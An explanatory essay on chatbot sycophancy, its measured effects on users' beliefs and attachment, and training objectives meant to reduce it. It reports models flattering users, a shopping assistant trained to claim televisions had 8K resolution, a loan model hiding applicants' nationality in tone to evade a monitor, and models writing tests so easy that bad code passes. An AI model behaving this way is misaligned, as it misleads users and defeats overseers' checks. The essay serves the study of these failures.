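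Large changes of mind were more common in the direction of the truth. When the unguarded GPT-4o argued against the theory, 16% of people moved 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. After the same model had raised belief, a second conversation rebutting its false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had begun. But those corrections came within minutes, and someone who has spent three weeks building a theory with a chatbot, as Allan Brooks did, may be harder to persuade.

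#### How both results can hold

The experiments on sycophancy and on conspiracy theories are compatible because researchers gave the chatbots different tasks. People respond to evidence that seems relevant to their own reasons, and a chatbot can supply such evidence for nearly any position. Its instructions or training largely determine which position it supports.

A sycophantic chatbot has no fixed position, so its effects can be hard to see in an average. Suppose it raises belief in a theory by 12 points among people who lean toward it and lowers belief by 12 points among an equal number who lean away. The average change is zero, but the two groups are now 24 points further apart.

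The subject of the conversation probably matters too. According to Shapira and colleagues, approval training is less able to change a chatbot's answers about settled facts than its answers about, say, who is to blame for a quarrel with a sister. The same commercial chatbot might therefore correct someone's belief that the moon landing was faked, but assure them that the sister is entirely to blame. Cheng and colleagues' test of 11 models gives some support to the idea that chatbots side with users in personal disputes. The models sided with the person asking in 51% of cases where the Reddit forum had judged that person to be in the wrong.

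### What people like and what changes their minds

People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred being misled, which makes training on turn-level approval more worrying. They rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6–9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Claude's users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

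Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabeled, for three turns each and then pick one to continue with. Participants chose the agreeable one 54.6% of the time. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. PsyPost reports that in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, validation was what made the conversations enjoyable. People may therefore prefer agreement without mistaking it for good advice, but a system trained on their choices would still learn to agree.

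How much people like a reply is a poor guide to how much it influences them. Cheng and colleagues showed people the same reply, labeled for some as coming from a human and for others as coming from an AI. People who saw the human label rated the reply higher, trusted it more and were more willing to return to its source, but the label did not significantly affect how much the reply changed their view of who was right. Someone who says they are skeptical of chatbots may be as easy to influence as anyone else.

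Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found a similar gap. In their first experiment, the model changed people's beliefs by about the same amount whether it argued for or against conspiracy theories. But people rated its arguments for the theories higher (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and found it more collaborative when it made them. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random rating of an argument for a theory would be higher than a random rating of an argument against one about 59% of the time. That is close to the 62% preference that made agreement the usual reply in the earlier runner's knee example. Training on such ratings would reward the conversations that made people's beliefs less accurate.

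### Several weeks of use

After one conversation, people can only predict whether they will return to the chatbot. Three trials have followed participants for longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on one by MIT and OpenAI. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran another in the UK, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The third is Ibrahim and colleagues' main experiment.

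| Trial | People | Length | What differed between groups | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 US adults | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | Text or one of two voices; open, personal or non-personal topics | 39% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Four weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Five levels of friendliness; emotional or political topics; memory or no memory | 89% |
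| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | Three weeks, 12 conversations | Agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | 84% with a chatbot, 90% without |

#### Loneliness and dependence

The randomized part of the MIT and OpenAI trial gives little support for the claim that chatbots make people lonely, though the trial is often cited as evidence for it. Every group used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't compare users with nonusers, and the differences between groups were small. At equal amounts of use, people who talked to ChatGPT by voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also 0.07 to 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on it, on a scale from 1 to 5.

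Even those differences are hard to interpret. People with a voice version used the chatbot for longer, and people who used it longer tended to be more dependent on it. Comparing people at equal amounts of use leaves out any harm the voice caused by keeping them talking.

Heavy users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, a result that attracted attention. But people chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way around. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row or sent few messages, so the results describe people who were willing to chat every day. No group got a more agreeable chatbot than another, so the trial can't show what sycophancy does.

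#### Agreement over three weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues varied how agreeable the chatbot was, and chose topics in which the person was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People with the agreeable chatbot came 0.37 points closer on a 7-point scale to preferring it over friends and family for advice than people with the neutral one did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent just as much time with other people.

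They were no more certain of their own views than with the neutral chatbot, and their certainty didn't rise over the three weeks. They also didn't become less intellectually humble or more inclined to think themselves better than average. Of these trials, this one comes closest to testing whether people's beliefs escalate, and it showed no sign that they do.

But the design left little opportunity for a spiral, because the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations and people picked a topic from a list of 16 each time. A runner who got the chatbot to agree on Monday that the pain was healing would have started over on Wednesday, quite possibly with a different topic, such as a difficult coworker.

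#### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk and colleagues varied how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship. They used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to make Llama 3.1 70B warmer or colder in small steps. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Developers usually train on ratings from first conversations, and these would exaggerate how much people enjoy a warm chatbot after a month.

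Attachment didn't fade in the same way. The sadness people felt when conversations ended grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions. The warm versions also increased people's desire for future AI companionship by 5.8 points. Across all versions, 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. A company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with return visits might keep rewarding the warm versions after people had begun to tire of them.

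The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking. The sessions were compulsory, so the researchers couldn't see who would have come back by choice, and sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The month of chatting with a warm version had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general well-being.

Repeated use did change one belief. People who spent the month with a warm version became more inclined to think that AI is conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100. In a parallel study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and could have been chance. The average shift after a month was small and far from a delusion. But all 19 people in Moore and colleagues' chat-log study had treated their chatbot as sentient, and this randomized trial shows that a month of friendliness alone can push ordinary users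 slightly in that direction.

### Trials that could detect a spiral

Participants in these trials spent very little time with their chatbots. Those in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. By contrast, Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words in roughly three weeks. A longer trial would help only if participants could return to the same idea each day with a chatbot that remembered it, and if the researchers tracked how firmly participants believed it.

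Severe cases are also too rare for trials of this size. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania, a trial with two groups of 1,000 people would average 0.7 cases per group. Even if an agreeable chatbot tripled that number, researchers would expect about two cases in one group and fewer than one in the other, a difference that could easily occur by chance. Tracking every participant's confidence in an idea of their own would make better use of a small sample, because it would also detect smaller changes.

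Researchers could recruit people who already talk to a chatbot for hours a day about a theory of their own and randomly give half of them a less agreeable version. If the chatbot's agreement had been sustaining their theories, that half should lose confidence in them faster. This design avoids giving people a chatbot designed to deepen a delusion, which would be wrong.

No published trial has varied the training objective either. Researchers changed the chatbots' behavior with instructions, a different voice or a steering vector, all of which act on a model after training. Companies do compare differently trained models in A/B tests, but the published results cover users' reactions and usage, not their beliefs. We have evidence that putting more weight on approval in training changes a model's replies, and separate evidence that agreeable replies change people. Nobody has measured both in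 one experiment, so we don't know whether training changes replies enough to affect what people believe. Meta's test of its heart-trained assistants could have shown this if the company had asked a sample of users about their beliefs before and after.

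## Tests of other training objectives

If rewarding approval of the next reply makes chatbots too agreeable, developers could reward something else. Researchers have tried penalizing flattery, scoring a reply by the conversation that follows it, and asking a judge to predict a reply's long-run effects. Their experiments mostly used small models, and they measured flattery, finished tasks or cheating rather than changes in users' beliefs over weeks.

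### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Besides working out when training raises agreement with false beliefs, Shapira and colleagues derived a correction. They require the trained model to agree with a user's false belief no more often than the base model did. Among the models that meet this requirement, they choose the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. A developer can get that model by subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every agreeing reply and then training as usual:

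$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's agreeing replies, and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. In the earlier example of the runner with knee pain, agreeing replies scored 1.0, corrections scored 0.5, and $\beta$ was 2. The penalty is 0.5, which cancels the gap between the two scores, so agreement stays at the base model's 30% instead of rising to 54%. The penalty is the same for every agreeing reply, so training still favors the better-written ones.

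The same penalty would work at the second turn, making the chance of two agreements in a row 15%, as in the base model, instead of 39%. But the model would keep the base model's tendency to stay consistent, so after agreeing once it would still agree again half the time.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts. This keeps average agreement steady but lets it rise on some prompts and fall on others. The developer also has to know when the user is wrong, since penalizing all agreement would teach the model to dispute true statements. Agreement can also be hard to detect, because a reply can support a belief just by leaving out objections. Training might then push the model toward kinds of flattery that a detector misses.

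Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty. They ran experiments on the problem it is meant to solve and found, for example, that a public model agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before.

The closest test of the remedy is *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activity, to recognize sycophantic replies. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward.

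Papadatos and Freedman had a chat model comment on 300 poems three times each: once with no hint of the user's opinion, once after the user said they really liked the poem, and once after the user said they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each stated opinion had made the feedback more positive. If the model ignored the user's opinion, its feedback would become more positive equally often in both cases, so the gap between the two rates measures sycophancy. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments widened this gap with the ordinary reward and narrowed it with the corrected reward.

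So a penalty can reverse the effect of optimization, at least for single comments on poems. But choosing among 32 comments is a weaker test than training, which changes what the model writes and gives it many more chances to produce flattery that the probe doesn't detect. Papadatos and Freedman also did not measure how much the penalty reduces other qualities, leaving that for later work.

### Scoring a reply by what comes after it

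A turn-level penalty still takes the conversation so far as given. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* proposed in 2024 that raters compare two complete conversations, because they often need to see the whole conversation to tell whether it achieved its purpose. Suppose one conversation ends with the runner booking an appointment with a physiotherapist and the other with a plan to run on the sore knee every day. A rater who sees both endings can mark the second conversation down for an early "Great progress!" But the rater may still prefer whichever conversation was more pleasant to read, and a single judgment on twenty replies doesn't show which of them caused the harm.

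Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, replaced the rated conversations with simulated ones. Their method gives each reply a score in four steps:

1. The chat model writes a candidate reply.
2. A second language model, playing a user with a particular goal, continues the conversation with the chat model for a few turns.
3. The resulting conversation gets a score for success at the task, plus another language model's rating of how engaging it was, minus a penalty for length.
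4. The average score over several such continuations becomes the reward for the candidate reply.

Scoring replies on the turns that follow them could correct the bias against clarifying questions that Meta's engineers noticed in thumbs-up data. In one of Wu and colleagues' coding examples, a judge scoring single replies rated a full program based on guesses, some of them wrong, above a question about what the user wanted. When the score included the next two turns, the question scored much higher than the program.

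They trained a small Llama model this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. The trained model did better by an average of 18.5% on tasks and 46.3% on "interactivity", a language model's rating of engagement. The task gains were modest in absolute terms. For instance, accuracy on hard math problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, while interactivity in document editing rose from 62 to 92 out of 100. The largest improvement was in interactivity, which the reward had measured by a judge's opinion.

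Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of the assistants over at least eight turns. The new model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original. Ratings of the new model rose as the conversation went on, while ratings of the original fell. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything." This suggests that a longer horizon may reduce passive agreement, though one comment is very weak evidence.

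The tasks also made a longer horizon unusually safe, because the simulated user always had a fixed goal, such as reproducing an existing article, and the model couldn't increase its reward by changing what the user wanted. A person who chats for company has no such fixed goal, so this safeguard would be missing. Looking two turns ahead also would not have caught a delusion like Allan Brooks's, which grew over three weeks.

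#### Better simulated users

Newer work has focused on the simulated user. *MIMESIS* (2026) first trained a model to imitate users, then froze it so that it couldn't adapt to the chat model during training. The chat model trained on complete conversations with this simulated user and received coaching notes based on the user's private reactions. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) used simulated users who hold back information. A model trained with them served such users no better than one trained with forthcoming users.

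*PRISM-X* (2026) reports a more worrying result for training against delusional spirals this way. In conversations with real people, when either the user or the chatbot was sycophantic, the other tended to become more sycophantic at the next turn. With simulated users, the chatbot became less sycophantic after the user became more so. Using such a simulator to look ahead during training could therefore produce predictions that a flattering exchange will correct itself, when with a real person it would probably get worse.

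#### Feedback after the outcome

Simulation can also show the rater what happened next. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *RLHS* (2025) with chatbots that advise shoppers. A simulated customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see which of three televisions have it, but the customer has to ask. The customer then buys a television or leaves.

The customer rates the chatbot either right after the conversation (ordinary feedback) or after learning how the purchase turned out (*hindsight* feedback). Liang and colleagues also calculated the customer's actual gain, which was −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price.

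As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while the real gain fell below zero. The model had learned to describe televisions without 8K resolution as having it. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and the real gain rose together. Human participants in an online study also did better with the hindsight-trained model.

Of these experiments, this one shows most directly that changing when people give approval can change whether a chatbot tells the truth. But the customer in it can check the television's resolution and still wants 8K after the purchase. A runner may have to wait months to learn whether advice about a knee was good, and a user who believes that a chatbot has revealed a secret mission may still be grateful for the whole conversation afterward.

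### A short horizon with a far-sighted judge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach. They worry that a model trained on long-run outcomes will find a strategy of several steps that scores well and that no human recognizes as harmful. Their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, trains the model only on the reward for its current step. An overseer supplies the foresight by estimating how useful the step will be later. If $r_t$ is the immediate reward at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the overseer's estimate, the two objectives are

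$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

Per-turn preference optimization already has the short horizon. For a chatbot, the developer would change the question put to the rater, perhaps asking which reply will leave this runner better off in a month instead of which reply is better.

The overseer must answer without seeing the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues showed why with a model that reviewed loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. They built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, which gave the model an incentive to cheat.

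Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably, but said the same finances left an otherwise identical English applicant with very little disposable income. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model trained with MONA did not do this, because it was not rewarded at the first step for making the second step easier.

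In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests so easy that bad programs passed. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training, but its programs did better on a separate set of proper tests.

The cheating came back when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and rewarded the summary according to the result, and the model again learned to hint at nationality. CollabLLM and RLHS also reward simulated outcomes, which Farquhar and colleagues rank among the less safe sources of approval. They say that RLHS-style hindsight feedback risks the multi-step cheating they are trying to prevent.

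For today's chatbots, the evidence still favors hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't fix sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns its reward in a single step. A short horizon also wouldn't stop agreement from compounding, which required no planning in the earlier two-turn example. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, since it may reduce performance and they consider today's risks limited. MONA would matter more for a future chatbot that could learn to flatter a user on Monday to get a better rating on Friday. Even then, the overseer would have to be someone other than the user, because a MONA model still gains by persuading whoever gives the approval.

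### Which changes in a user are acceptable

Training with a longer horizon can account for harm that appears late, but it can also reward the model for making the user easier to please, as in the earlier example of the race documentary that made a jogger click more. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed this conflict using small examples in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

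In one example, a viewer named Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy content. If the system shows him some anyway, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates such content +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it looks at least three steps ahead. In another example, clickbait gets a high rating now but loses the viewer's trust later. A system that looks only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will not. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

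A short horizon can also rule out some kinds of influence altogether. A system can't learn a ten-step plan to change someone's views if its training excludes outcomes that far ahead. That limit also prevents it from learning to teach a difficult subject over ten steps.

Carroll and colleagues considered a simple class of cases in which a user can change only once and never change back. They proved that if the changed user would give higher ratings on average than the original user ever could, changing the user becomes the best strategy once the horizon is long enough, because the later gains outweigh any early loss. This is the danger in training a chatbot to maximize retention. If lonelier or more deluded people come back more reliably, a system optimizing over a long enough horizon has an incentive to make people lonelier or more deluded. The theorem doesn't establish whether such people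 do come back more reliably.

A developer might instead choose a training objective that specifies whose judgment counts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives, and each either permits harmful influence in some example or is too cautious to be practical. The table shows how a system would treat Bob under five of them.

| Whose judgment the system satisfies | What it does |
|---|---|
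| Bob's at each moment, over three or more steps | Converts him |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even with a horizon of one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one |
| Bob's next reaction only | Leaves him alone, but chooses clickbait in the other example |
| Every possible Bob's, so that none is worse off than without the system | Does nothing |

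Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF partly resembles the second row. A rater judges a reply after reading it, and by then the reply may already have changed the rater's mind. Influence is therefore possible even with a horizon of one turn.

We can't tell from the numbers in Bob's case whether converting him is wrong. Suppose a runner hates strength exercises, rates the first session −100, and then comes to value later sessions at +100 each. The arithmetic is the same, but many people would thank a chatbot that had pushed them through the first session. To treat the two cases differently, a developer has to decide which preference shifts are legitimate, perhaps by asking whether the person knew what was happening or whether the chatbot told the truth. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a neat formula for this, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to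 help one another acceptably without one.

The problem is easier for false beliefs than for tastes. A developer doesn't need a theory of which changes in a user are legitimate to decide that a chatbot shouldn't tell a man he can't die, and the agreement penalty requires only a way to recognize that the belief is false. Companionship, politics and quarrels are harder. For example, a user who has come to prefer the chatbot's company to that of friends may sincerely approve of the change, and no fact would prove the user wrong.

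### Stated objectives and outside checks

When OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update in 2025, it said it would revise how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." It also promised training and hidden instructions that steer the model away from sycophancy, more testing by users before release, and a choice of default personalities. OpenAI described its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, as the starting point for shaping that behavior. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings then help teach the models to apply the document's principles.

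OpenAI didn't say in the statement how it would measure long-term satisfaction. A survey a month after a conversation would work much like hindsight feedback, and could catch bad advice that the user came to regret. The ratings from Claude's users suggest that it would be less useful for people who still believed what they had been told. If OpenAI measured satisfaction by return visits, it would be rewarding retention, which would create the incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe.

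Companies' goals for their products can also influence their training objectives, though the two differ. Meta judged new versions of its AI characters on how much people used them, and a company that does this could still select for engagement even if it removed engagement from training.

People outside these companies can test how a finished chatbot behaves. *FIGS* (2026), for example, measures sycophancy over several turns. In a check on 100 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 67–72% of the time, GLM 5.3 57–64% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 38–42%. These rates changed little when a different model played the user. But another failure rate in the same test rose steeply with a stronger simulated user, so some of these measures are less dependable than others.

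A low failure rate would show that a company had kept a promise to reduce sycophancy, but not whether it had changed its reward, added a hidden instruction or trained the model on similar tests. Papadatos and Freedman's method requires access to the reward model, which many leading developers don't release. To check a claim about long-term satisfaction, outsiders would need to know how the company defines satisfaction, how long after a conversation it measures it, and how much weight it gives satisfaction relative to daily use. Someone with only a ChatGPT account can't find this out, though the state attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI's records in June 2026 may be able to.
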